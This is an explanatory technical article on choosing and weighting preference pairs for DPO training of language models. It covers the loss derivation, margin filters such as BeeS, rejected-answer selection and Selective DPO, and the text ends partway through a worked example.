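# Choosing and weighting preference pairs for language model training: margin filters, self-rewarding and multiple reference models

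## How does training on preference pairs work, and where can data selection enter?

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked chosen (better) and the other rejected (worse). Developers train a language model on such pairs after it has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, in most cases, after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers. The result of SFT is called the SFT model. Unlike example answers, preference pairs also show the model what to avoid. They are often easier to collect, too, because people can tell which of two answers is better even when they could not easily write a good one.

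Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the standard method for learning directly from preference pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). DPO applies the same loss to every pair in the dataset, but the pairs are not equally useful. Some are mislabelled, some contain two answers of nearly equal quality, and some depend on a distinction that a small model may be unable to make. Researchers have therefore tried to select pairs or weight some more heavily than others.

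The largest recipes no longer centre on pair training. According to *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026), it was a regular stage in 2024. Llama 3 went through six rounds that each ended in SFT and then DPO, and Tülu 3 put DPO between SFT and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Olmo 3 kept the Tülu order in December 2025. The 2026 frontier recipes in the survey centre on reinforcement learning and on distillation from several specialist teachers into one student. DPO does not appear by name in any of them, though MiMo Flash v2 trains its teachers with "older style" recipes, which could include it. Smaller and more open projects still use DPO. The Japanese model family in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) is post-trained with SFT and then DPO, and *Limite 1B* (2026) uses one pass of DPO after distillation, alongside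 reinforcement learning. *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting training data, still lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the typical trio.

### From comparisons to a loss

The starting point is a statistical model of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and it turns two scores into a probability that a labeller prefers the first answer:

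$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. If the two scores are equal, each response is equally likely to be preferred. The higher-scored response is preferred with probability 73% when the gap is 1 and 95% when it is 3. Because only the gap matters, adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability, and the derivation of DPO relies on this.

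In RLHF, developers first fit a reward model, a network that outputs such a score, to the labelled pairs. They then train the language model (the "policy", in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning) to write answers with high scores, subject to a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The frozen model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's distribution over answers has moved from the reference policy's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on answers like those in its training data, and because an unpenalised policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The procedure is computationally demanding because it keeps four models in memory at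 once (policy, reference, reward and value) and generates new answers at every step (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*).

Rafailov and colleagues removed the reward model and the reinforcement learning loop with a piece of algebra. The objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

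In words: take the reference policy's probability for each answer, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. $Z(x)$ does the rescaling. It is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which makes it far too expensive to compute. But one can solve the equation for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

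Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term with $Z(x)$ is identical for both answers, so it cancels. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that a language model can output. Put the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, ask for the labels to be as probable as possible, and the result is the DPO loss for a pair with chosen answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$:

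$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

The quantity $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the implicit reward of an answer. A pair's implicit margin is the difference between its two answers' implicit rewards, which is the whole expression inside $\sigma$. An external margin is the difference between the two answers' scores from a separate reward model or judge. The two margins can differ for the same pair, so a claim about "large-margin pairs" is unclear unless the reader knows which margin it refers to.

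The remaining choices are the reference policy and $\beta$. If the SFT model that produced the answers is not available, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tune a substitute on the chosen answers, so that the reference resembles the source of the data. Lambert explains in *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course that a large $\beta$ keeps the model close to the reference, while a small one lets it move further away and risks over-optimisation. The value varies widely in practice; the developers of LLM-jp-4 set it to 0.5, while Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, use 0.01. Lambert also points out that DPO moves towards a fixed optimum determined by the dataset and $\beta$, whereas online reinforcement learning keeps drawing new answers during training. If so, nothing later in a DPO run makes up for a poor choice of pairs.

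### How much each pair counts

All pairs share one formula, but they do not have equal influence on the model, and the gradient gives the exact amount. Write $m$ for the implicit margin, so that the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$. Its derivative with respect to $m$ is $-(1-\sigma(m))$, which equals $-\sigma(-m)$. The margin itself depends on the trainable parameters only through the two log-probabilities of $\pi_\theta$, because the reference policy is frozen. The chain rule then gives

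$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\, (g_c - g_r)$$

where $g_c$ is the gradient of the log-probability that the trained model gives to the chosen answer, and $g_r$ the same for the rejected answer. A training step moves against the gradient of the loss. The bracket pushes the chosen answer up relative to the rejected one, and $\sigma(-m)$ is the weight of the pair.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training has raised the chosen answer's log-probability by 2 relative to the reference policy, making it about 7.4 times as likely, and lowered the rejected answer's log-probability by 1. The implicit margin is then $0.1 \times (2-(-1)) = 0.3$, the loss is about 0.554, and the weight is about 0.426.

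| Implicit margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| +3 (right order, by a lot) | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| +0.3 (the worked example) | 0.554 | 0.426 |
| 0 (start of training) | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| −3 (wrong order, by a lot) | 3.049 | 0.953 |

DPO gives the pair at −3 about twenty times the weight of the pair at +3. It therefore already contains a form of data selection, which favours the pairs that the model gets wrong. A filter that keeps the easy pairs and discards the hard ones works against this weighting, because it removes the pairs that plain DPO would have weighted most heavily.

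The conflict is real but smaller than the factor of twenty suggests. The trained model usually starts as a copy of the reference policy, so every margin starts at zero and every pair starts with weight 0.5. The weighting then mainly reduces the influence of easy pairs, because the weight of a pair the model has learned well can fall almost to zero, while even a pair it gets badly wrong can at most double its starting weight, since no weight can exceed 1.

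How fast the loss reduces a pair's weight depends on $\beta$. A margin of 3 requires a log-ratio difference of 6 at LLM-jp-4's $\beta$ of 0.5, 30 at 0.1, and 300 at 0.01. A small $\beta$ also lets the model move further, so margins do not shrink in proportion to $\beta$. In one analysis, Gao and colleagues count a pair as learned once its margin stays above 0.4. At that margin the weight is still 0.40, four fifths of its starting value.

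A more serious limit is that the weight depends only on the margin, and a negative margin can have several causes. The model may have something to learn from the pair. The label may be wrong, in which case DPO gives the most weight to a pair that teaches the wrong preference. Or the distinction may be too hard for the model to learn, the explanation Gao and colleagues favour. No function of $m$ can separate these cases, so separating them requires information from outside the loss.

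The weight cannot simply be removed, either, because Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version of the loss without it can make the language model degenerate. This finding is not evidence against easy-pair filters, which keep the weight and change the pairs it applies to. Removing the weight, by contrast, keeps training at full strength on pairs that the model has already learned.

The margin can grow even while the chosen answer becomes less likely, if the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. With log-ratios of −1 for the chosen answer and −4 for the rejected one, the margin at $\beta = 0.1$ is again 0.3. The loss and weight are the same as in the worked example, but the chosen answer has dropped to 37% of its former probability. Lambert shows this happening in a DPO run on a 1B Olmo model, where the margin widens while the log-probability of the chosen answer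 drifts down. Length can also affect the margin, because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so small changes per token can add up to a large log-ratio in a long answer. LLM-jp-4's training uses the plain sum, while the recipe in *Limite 1B* averages over length. These properties also affect any method that sorts pairs by implicit margin.

### Where selection can enter

Building a preference pair starts with choosing where its answers come from. The original DPO procedure samples two answers per prompt from the reference policy, and people compare them. Many projects instead reuse public datasets, whose answers may come from quite different models. A pair is called on-policy if its answers come from the model being trained. For LLM-jp-4, Liu and colleagues sampled four answers per prompt from the SFT model, and an open model, gpt-oss-120b, judged each answer's helpfulness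 on a scale from 1 to 10.

Four answers make six possible pairs, so the next step is to choose which to use. Liu and colleagues paired the best-scoring answer with the worst, allowing up to two rejected answers when several tied for worst. They kept a helpfulness pair only if its best score was above 6 and the external margin was at least 2. For safety prompts, scored from 1 to 5, the best score had to be above 3 and the margin at least 1. They also dropped pairs in which one final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to keep the model from learning length in place of quality. Pairing best with worst selects for large external margins even before a threshold is applied, so measuring the threshold's own effect would require a comparison that holds the pairing method fixed.

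Instead of dropping a pair, one can multiply its loss by a weight. Wang and colleagues write many post-training methods in a common form, with a coefficient that sets how strongly training reinforces each token. In SFT the coefficient is 1 for every token. In rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model only on its correct sampled answers, the coefficient is 1 for those answers and 0 for the rest. A filter is therefore a weight with only two values, and the choice between filtering and weighting depends largely on how much one trusts the score used to judge the data.

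Changing the reference policy alters the implicit margin of every pair, and therefore its weight. This is the least obvious place to intervene because the data stay the same. If the reference policy differs from the initial model, the margins are not zero at the first step, so some pairs already count for more than others.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the variants by data strategy, learning framework (such as offline or online), constraint mechanism and model property, which covers more than selection. The list used here instead follows the order in which a developer makes the choices: answers, pairs, filters, weights and reference policy.

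### Two meanings of "reference model", and a unit of cost

The term "reference model" has two uses in this literature, and both can occur in one formula. Most authors use it for the frozen model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in the DPO loss, also called the reference policy. In Selective DPO, Gao and colleagues' selection method, they use it for a model that they train with DPO on one half of the data and then use only to score the other half. They note the clash and call the frozen model the "reference SFT model". "Held-out scorer" is a clearer name for the model trained on half the data.

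A held-out scorer gives a validation loss for each pair it has not trained on. This is the ordinary DPO loss, with the scorer in place of $\pi_\theta$ and the reference policy still in the denominators. It equals $-\log\sigma$ of the scorer's implicit margin, so for a single scorer, ranking pairs by validation loss reverses their ranking by implicit margin. A validation loss above 0.693 means that the scorer puts the two answers in the wrong order. "Hard pair" can mean a pair with a high validation loss, or one with a small or negative implicit or external margin. The external margin may disagree with the other two measures.

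Selecting data takes computation, and hours on particular hardware are hard to compare across papers. A convenient unit is the plain DPO run, one DPO pass over the whole dataset. Gao and colleagues split the data in half three times and train a scorer on each half, so the six scorers together take three plain DPO runs. The final training on the easiest half brings the total to 3.5, plus the work of scoring every pair three times, which needs no gradient updates. The unit leaves out the computation used to produce the data. LLM-jp-4's pairs, for example, required generating four answers per prompt and scoring each with a large judge model.

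### Datasets and benchmarks

Three datasets recur in the experiments. UltraFeedback is a public collection of prompts with answers from several models, rated by GPT-4. Most experiments use its "binarized" version, which keeps one chosen and one rejected answer per prompt. Some of these pairs are mislabelled. Argilla-7k (in full, Argilla-dpo-mix-7k) is a small mixture of about 7,000 pairs with a reputation for quality. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's public set of human comparisons of assistant answers, collected for helpfulness and harmlessness.

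The usual benchmarks use a language model as the judge, so its biases can affect the scores. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts and measures how often the judge prefers a model's answers to those of GPT-4-Turbo. It reports both a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which corrects statistically for answer length. Arena-Hard also reports a win rate, against an older GPT-4 version (GPT-4-0314), with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 or GPT-4-Turbo grades each answer from 1 to 10 without comparing it to another model's answer.

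Plain DPO already raises these scores considerably, so a selection method has to beat the scores after DPO. For a Mistral 7B SFT model and UltraFeedback, Gao and colleagues list a length-controlled win rate of 8.4% before DPO and 15.1% after it, figures taken from an earlier paper. The raw win rate rises from 6.2% to 12.5%, the Arena-Hard score from 1.3% to 10.4%, and the MT-Bench score, with GPT-4 as judge, from 6.3 to 7.3. The length-controlled win rate of a Llama 3 8B SFT model rises more, from 6.2% to 18.2%.

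## How are pairs chosen by a reward model's margin, and what does it gain?

The most common way to select pairs is to sample a few answers per prompt, score them with a reward model or a judge, pair the best with the worst, and drop the pair if its external margin is below a threshold. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) uses this best-against-worst pairing and cites earlier work in which as few as five samples per prompt gave significant gains.

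Liu and colleagues still used the rule for LLM-jp-4 in October 2026. For helpfulness data, they required a top score above 6 and a gap of at least 2 across four answers. The gap makes the label more likely to be right. The minimum score excludes pairs whose chosen answer is poor, even if it is clearly the better one, such as a pair scored 4 and 1. After the limits on length, 154,561 pairs remained for the 8B model and 144,131 for the larger one.

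A margin threshold also shifts the mix of prompts towards those on which the model is inconsistent. The 8B dataset has 5,000 pairs from one mathematics source at low reasoning effort and another 5,000 at medium, but only 874 at high effort. This is probably because a model that reasons for longer often solves a problem in all four attempts, which leaves no gap between their scores. The limits on length may also have removed some pairs.

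*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes a similar rule from September 2026. Its composite score combines a judge's ratings with the language of the reasoning and the lengths of the reasoning and answer, and the scores of the chosen and rejected answers must differ by at least 1.0. This rule yields 12,204 pairs for an 8B model and 14,679 for a 30B model from 60,850 prompts. LLM-jp-4's recipe limits the difference in length between the two answers, while the Cantonese recipe requires the chosen answer to be longer, so each of its pairs also rewards length.

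An older filter tests only the chosen answer. In *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) start each training epoch by sampling one answer per prompt from the current model. If a reward model scores this answer above the dataset's chosen answer, they discard the pair for the rest of training. The filter ignores the margin between the chosen and rejected answers. If the model's own answer scores 5, they discard a pair scored 3 and 0 but keep a pair scored 6 and 5.9. They focus on the chosen answer because the probabilities of all answers to a prompt sum to one, so when DPO raises the probability of a poor chosen answer, it takes probability away from better ones. They argue that lowering the probability of a good rejected answer does less harm, because many other good answers remain. They tested small models, with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.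 LLM-jp-4's minimum score applies the same idea with less compute, since it needs no new samples in each epoch.

### Label noise and the case for large margins

*Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical reason for preferring large margins and bases a selection method called BeeS on it. The paper assumes that an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features, $r(x,y)=\langle\phi(x,y),\omega^*\rangle$, with true weights $\omega^*$. If labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with these scores, a reward model fitted to enough labels recovers $\omega^*$. The paper then adds an error $\zeta$ to each comparison, so that the labeller acts on the gap $\Delta r + \zeta$ instead of the true gap $\Delta r$.

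If a pair has a true gap of 2, the better answer should win 88% of the time. With an error of +2 or −2, each equally likely, the labeller acts on a gap of 4 or 0, and the better answer wins 98% or 50% of the time, which averages to 74%. A model fitted to these labels gives a gap of 1.05 instead of 2. The errors don't cancel because the logistic curve flattens at the top: widening the gap by 2 adds 10 percentage points, while narrowing it by 2 removes 38. The fitted weights therefore move towards zero, which Deng and colleagues call parameter shrinkage. With unlimited noise, each answer wins half the time, and the best fit is $\omega = 0$.

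Selecting pairs with large margins pushes the weights in the opposite direction, because errors rarely reverse the order of such pairs. If the selection uses the noisy margin, it also favours pairs whose error happened to be positive. The selected labels are then more clear-cut than the true scores justify, and the fitted weights come out too large ("parameter inflation"). The derivation shows that the two biases have opposite signs, but not that they cancel or at what threshold they would.

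Inflation can continue without limit, because the loss keeps falling as the weights grow if the model can order all the selected pairs correctly. Deng and colleagues therefore call for regularisation or early stopping. When they trained the Instruct versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for two epochs on 6,000 large-margin pairs with $\beta = 0.01$, the models sometimes produced repeated or chaotic text, and their win rates fell by more than 10 points. In the Mistral run, the log-probability of the chosen answers dropped from −400 to −1,400, and that of the rejected answers from −600 to −4,600. Lowering the learning rate or stopping after the first epoch avoided the problem.

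### How BeeS combines two margins

Filtering for large margins requires choosing which model's margins to use, because they can differ widely. On UltraFeedback, Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between external and implicit margins. Some pairs with a high implicit margin have a strongly negative external margin, and some with a high external margin have a strongly negative implicit one. Implicit margins from a 1B and a 3B Llama model, however, agree closely. Two external reward models can also disagree, even when they perform about equally on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The responses that one model scores best and worst can receive nearly equal scores from the other.

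BeeS uses the agreement between model sizes. Deng and colleagues train a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with DPO on 2,000 random pairs. They then compute an implicit margin for every pair in the dataset from the model's probabilities before and after this training, and these margins can also be used for a larger model. (They leave out the factor $\beta$, so at $\beta = 0.1$ their implicit margins are ten times as large as under the earlier definition.) The external margin comes from an 8B Skywork reward model.

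Each margin $m_i$ then becomes a number between 0 and 1 by linear scaling between a lower bound $L$ and an upper bound $U$:

$$p_i = \frac{\min(\max(m_i, L), U) - L}{U - L}$$

They set $L$ to −2 and place $U$ where the upper tail of the margins thins out, which limits the influence of outliers. The combined value treats the $p_i$ as independent pieces of evidence that the label is right:

$$P = \frac{\prod_i p_i}{\prod_i p_i + \prod_i (1-p_i)}$$

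If both sources give 0.8, the result is $0.64/(0.64+0.04) = 0.94$, higher than either. If one gives 0.8 and the other 0.3, it is $0.24/(0.24+0.14) = 0.63$. If one gives 0.5, the result equals the other source's value. If one gives 0, the result is 0 and the pair is ruled out, unless the other gives exactly 1. BeeS keeps the pairs with the highest $P$.

These numbers are not calibrated probabilities. If $U$ is 6, for example, a margin of zero becomes 0.25, so a tie counts as evidence against the label. This matters less for a ranking than for a forecast, but the choice of $U$ does affect how much each source counts. Because the sources are assumed to be independent, adding a second implicit margin from a similar small model would count almost the same evidence twice.

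### What a selected tenth of the data gains

The main experiments train on 6,000 pairs, which is a tenth of the dataset, and start from either Llama 3 8B after SFT or Meta's Instruct version. In Llama-UltraFeedback, the answers come from the Instruct model, which makes the pairs on-policy for that model. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent.

| Training pairs | SFT, UltraFeedback | Instruct, UltraFeedback | SFT, Llama-UltraFeedback | Instruct, Llama-UltraFeedback |
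|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 22.9 | 9.6 | 22.9 |
| Random 10% | 12.3 | 22.7 | 11.6 | 31.5 |
| Largest external margins, 10% | 16.6 | 26.3 | 21.1 | 35.1 |
| Largest implicit margins, 10% | 19.3 | 29.7 | 18.9 | 33.7 |
| BeeS, 10% | 19.5 | 30.0 | 21.7 | 36.4 |
| All pairs | 17.3 | 28.6 | 19.9 | 32.3 |

BeeS beats the random tenth by 5 to 10 points. Its lead over the full dataset is smaller, at 1.4 to 4 points, or 3.6 to 4 on raw win rates. The abstract reports a 3% to 8% improvement over full training, but several length-controlled figures are below that range. Combining the margins adds little over using the better one alone. On UltraFeedback, the implicit margin alone comes within about 0.3 points of BeeS, and on Llama-UltraFeedback the external margin comes within 1.3. The benefit of combining them is that a developer doesn't need to know in advance which will work better.

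In other Instruct models, training on 6,000 pairs chosen by BeeS gave a higher length-controlled win rate than training on all the pairs. The rate was 26.0% rather than 18.0% for Mistral 7B, and 46.2% rather than 39.7% for Qwen 2.5 7B. For Qwen 2.5 14B, the two rates were almost the same, at 50.2% and 50.0%. Training Mistral on all the pairs had barely improved on the starting model's 17.1%, so part of its gain from BeeS may reflect a weak baseline. These comparisons also don't include a model trained on a random tenth of the pairs.

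That omission matters because training on less data sometimes gave better results even when the pairs were chosen at random. When Deng and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B, 2,000 random pairs beat the full dataset on TL;DR, a set of Reddit summaries (46.5% against 36.8%), and slightly on UltraFeedback (82.9% against 81.0%). Choosing 2,000 pairs with BeeS scored 83.3% on TL;DR and 91.7% on UltraFeedback. On HH-RLHF, however, the full dataset beat the random pairs (92.0% against 84.3%). Choosing the pairs with the largest implicit margins scored 92.3%, BeeS 90.3% and the largest external margins 82.3%. With 400 test prompts, the sampling error of each figure is around 1.5 points, so the top three are hard to tell apart, and the external margin gave no advantage over random selection.

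In the same experiments, training on the pairs with the most negative implicit margins gave win rates of only 20% to 37%. The loss on these pairs fell as quickly as on the most positive ones, so a fast drop in loss doesn't show that a pair is useful. Pairs with margins near zero also did worse than randomly chosen pairs, by 3 to 10 points, which conflicts with methods that deliberately keep small implicit margins. The benefit of BeeS therefore seems to come from more than removing reversed labels.

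Deng and colleagues also applied BeeS to online training, in which the current model answers 20,000 new prompts in each of three rounds. They kept a quarter of the pairs, 5,000 per round. After the last round, the SFT model's length-controlled win rate was 32.3% with selection and 29.0% without it, and the Instruct model's was 48.5% with selection and 44.5% without. After the first round, the SFT model had been slightly worse with selection (16.4% against 17.6%). They did not test a random quarter of the pairs, and they ran each experiment once, arguing that such runs are expensive and relatively robust.

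Selecting pairs and training on them takes roughly as much compute as one plain DPO run, compared with two for full training over two epochs. Two epochs on all of UltraFeedback took about 9 hours on four A100 GPUs, so a plain one-epoch DPO run takes about 4.5 hours, and two epochs on a tenth of the data take 0.2 of a run. Most of the compute goes to scoring. At the reported rate of two hours per 100,000 answers, a reward model needs a little over half a run to score UltraFeedback's 122,000 answers, and scoring with the 3B model before and after training adds perhaps 0.2. Online, selection saves a smaller share of the time because the answers must still be generated first. Generation and scoring take 3.5 hours per round, and by the same arithmetic selection cuts training from about 3 hours to 45 minutes.

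### How bad should the rejected answer be?

BeeS chooses among existing pairs, but a developer who samples the answers can also decide how good the chosen answer and how bad the rejected one should be. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied this choice in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, using hundreds of answers per prompt. They found that pairing the best answer with the worst does not reliably improve results as the number of samples grows. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 45.2% with 5 samples, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

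They then sampled 200 answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, scored them with the reward model ArmoRM, and computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores for that prompt. From each set they took seven answers: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to $\mu$, $\mu\pm\sigma$ and $\mu\pm2\sigma$. Seven answers form 21 pairs, so they built 21 datasets and trained four models on each. Pairing a chosen answer at $\mu+2\sigma$ with a rejected one at $\mu-2\sigma$ worked best in most cases, and Llama Instruct reached 48.2% with it. When the chosen answer was the highest-scoring one, replacing the lowest-scoring answer with the one at $\mu-2\sigma$ as the rejected answer raised the result from 43.1% to 48.1%.

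Repeating the experiment with 400 samples, again using Llama Instruct and the best answer as the chosen one, shows how broad the good region is.

| Position of the rejected answer | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Minimum | 42.0 |
| $\mu-2\sigma$ | 49.1 |
| $\mu-\sigma$ | 48.3 |
| $\mu$ | 48.2 |
| $\mu+\sigma$ | 42.3 |
| $\mu+2\sigma$ | 28.4 |

Any choice from $\mu-2\sigma$ up to the mean works about equally well, so the data support avoiding both extremes more strongly than they support the number 2. Even the weakest datasets left the models no worse than before DPO, so in this experiment pairs with a small margin were wasted but did not harm the models.

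Xiao and colleagues attribute the poor results from using the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one to saturation. The expected gap between the best and worst of $n$ samples grows roughly as $2\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores, and they argue that the log-sigmoid of this gap flattens, leaving little to learn. But the DPO loss does not contain the reward model's scores, so at the start of training every pair has the same weight, however far apart its scores are. Their more helpful observation is that best-against-worst pairs gave the lowest training loss but not the best win rate. Perhaps the worst of 200 answers is obviously broken, and a model can learn to avoid such answers without learning much about ordinary ones.

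Their practical recipe takes the worst of five random answers as the rejected one and the best of all $n$ as the chosen one. They use the worst of five to approximate $\mu-2\sigma$, but if scores are normally distributed, it lies only about $1.2\sigma$ below the mean on average, which is still within the good region. The worst of four, which LLM-jp-4 uses, lies about $1\sigma$ below, so a developer who samples only four or five answers can keep the ordinary rule.

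At five samples the recipe is identical to best-against-worst pairing, which gives these baselines:

| Model | Before DPO (%) | Best against worst of 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, SFT | 7.5 | 16.6 |
| Mistral 7B, SFT | 6.9 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 23.8 | 45.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.6 | 31.0 |

Results then rose for all four models as $n$ grew to 200, except for a slight drop in Llama Instruct between 100 and 200. The gain is modest for the extra computation. Llama Instruct reached 49.1% with 400 samples, compared with 45.2% with five in the paper's own runs. An earlier paper's DPO baseline, also with five samples, reached 48.2%.

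### A score that picks good answers can build poor pairs

Two scorers can agree on the best answer and still produce different preference pairs. If both rank answer A first, but one ranks B last and the other ranks C last, pairing the best answer with the worst gives A over B for one scorer and A over C for the other. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) states formally that, for a fixed pool of answers and training recipe, DPO depends on the scoring rule only through the pairs it produces.

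They tested this on a task in which a 1.5B language model proposes engine designs. A design must be feasible and have the right mass, and a separate score predicts each. A "hard gate" applies a feasibility threshold, then ranks by mass. The alternatives add the two scores, with a weight $w$ on feasibility. They used each rule to build 4,000 pairs from the same pool of answers. The table's middle columns give the average differences in feasibility and mass error between the chosen and rejected designs.

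| Rule for ranking | Feasibility difference | Mass difference | Success with one answer (%) | Success with the pick of 16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard gate | 0.48 | 0.63 | 31.1 | 75.8 |
| Sum, $w=1$ | 0.64 | 0.11 | 13.4 | 59.6 |
| Sum, $w=0.005$ | 0.13 | 0.82 | 25.8 | 57.1 |
| Sum, $w=0.1$ | 0.48 | 0.52 | 31.2 | 77.0 |

On validation data, $w=0.005$ was the best weight for picking an answer. It worked badly for building pairs, because the chosen and rejected designs differed in mass but hardly in feasibility, so the model learned little about feasibility. Cieślak and Łubiński had registered a prediction that this rule would come within 4 points of the gate, but it missed by almost 19.

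The mismatch did not appear on a second task, signal processing for heart recordings. There, the selection weight and the gate shared between 80% and 99.5% of their pairs across three model families, and the trained models differed by at most 0.7 points. Low overlap is less informative, since $w=0.1$ shared only 15% of its pairs with the gate and trained just as well. The paper's own criterion for choosing a pair-building weight failed its preregistered test in all three families, and the paper describes the evidence as "one-directional and thin". The remaining advice is to compare a new rule's pairs with those of a trusted rule before training, and to use the trusted rule's pairs if the overlap is low.

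### When a large margin is the wrong signal

The shrinkage argument depends more on the error $\zeta$ being independent of the answers than on it being small. Deng and colleagues derive the effect for errors that are small compared with the margin, but shrinkage follows at any size if errors are equally likely in both directions. If a scorer adds a bonus for length, however, the error has the same sign whenever the chosen answer is longer, so it doesn't average out. The fitted weights then gain a component that rewards length. Selecting pairs with large margins strengthens this component, because pairs with a large bonus are the most likely to pass the threshold.

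Selecting pairs with large margins also tends to select large errors in the reward model's scores, even when those errors are random. If the true gaps in quality and the errors are both normally distributed around zero with equal spread, half of any observed margin is error on average, whether the margin is 1 or 5. A pair with a larger margin is still more likely to be in the right order, so the filter works, but the margin overstates the difference in quality.

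Scorer errors do more harm when answers are picked from the extremes of many samples. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a test on school mathematics with 32 answers per problem. A perfect checker found a correct answer 77.2% of the time. This fell to 53.1% when 10% of its verdicts were flipped and to 28.7% when 30% were flipped, compared with 20.9% for a random choice. A checker that judged only format reached 21.3%, even though a scorer can measure format accurately. The test used single answers and yes-or-no verdicts, but the top answer in a best-against-worst pair comes from the same kind of search.

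A reward model can also be accurate on one kind of prompt and misleading on another. Deng and colleagues suspect that this explains the external margin's poor result on HH-RLHF. *When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (2026) studies the problem in vision-language models trained on pairs of the best and worst responses, as scored by a frozen verifier. What these models learn on one set of tasks can make them worse at others.

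Length bias may contribute to some of BeeS's gains, but it can't account for all of them. In three of the four Llama settings, the length correction shrinks the lead over training on all pairs from about 4 points to between 1.4 and 2.2, as one would expect if selection favoured longer answers. But for Mistral, the correction increases the lead from 1.8 to 8 points. After three online rounds, the models trained on BeeS pairs also wrote shorter answers than those trained on all pairs.

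Combining two margins protects only against errors that the sources do not share. BeeS takes its implicit margin from a model trained on the dataset's own labels. If those labels and the reward model are both biased towards long answers, a long chosen answer gets a high value from each, and the formula turns 0.8 and 0.8 into 0.94 because of the answer's length rather than its quality. Limiting the difference in length between the chosen and rejected answers, as Liu and colleagues did, addresses that error directly.

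## How do models trained on halves of the data find pairs that are too hard?

A filter based on a reward model's margins inherits that model's errors. Selective DPO, a method from Gao and colleagues, does not use a reward model. It measures how well models trained on one half of the dataset predict the labels in the other half. The final model then trains only on the pairs with the most predictable labels.

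They also give a reason this should work. In their view, a correctly labelled pair can still do harm if the distinction between its two answers exceeds the model's capacity. If so, a larger model should be able to use more of the same dataset. This capacity hypothesis claims more than that some pairs are bad for training, and the method could work even if the hypothesis were false.

### The procedure

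1. Split the dataset at random into two halves.
2. Train one copy of the SFT model on each half with ordinary DPO, for one pass. These are the held-out scorers.
3. With each scorer, compute the validation loss of every pair in the half it did not train on.
4. Repeat with two new random splits. There are now six scorers, and each pair has three validation losses.
5. Average the three losses and sort the pairs from lowest to highest.
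6. Keep the easiest share, which is half for UltraFeedback, and train a fresh copy of the SFT model on it with DPO, from easy to hard.

A dataset of four pairs is enough to show the arithmetic. Four pairs can be split into two halves in exactly three ways, so pair A gets one score from a model trained on C and D, one from a model trained on B and D, and one from a model trained on B and C. Suppose the scorers give these implicit margins:

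| Pair | Three held-out margins | Three validation losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2, 1.0, 1.4 | 0.26, 0.31, 0.22 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.5, 0.3, 0.7 | 0.47, 0.55, 0.40 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.6, −0.5, 0.1 | 0.44, 0.97, 0.64 | 0.69 |
| D | −1.0, −0.6, −1.4 | 1.31, 1.04, 1.62 | 1.32 |

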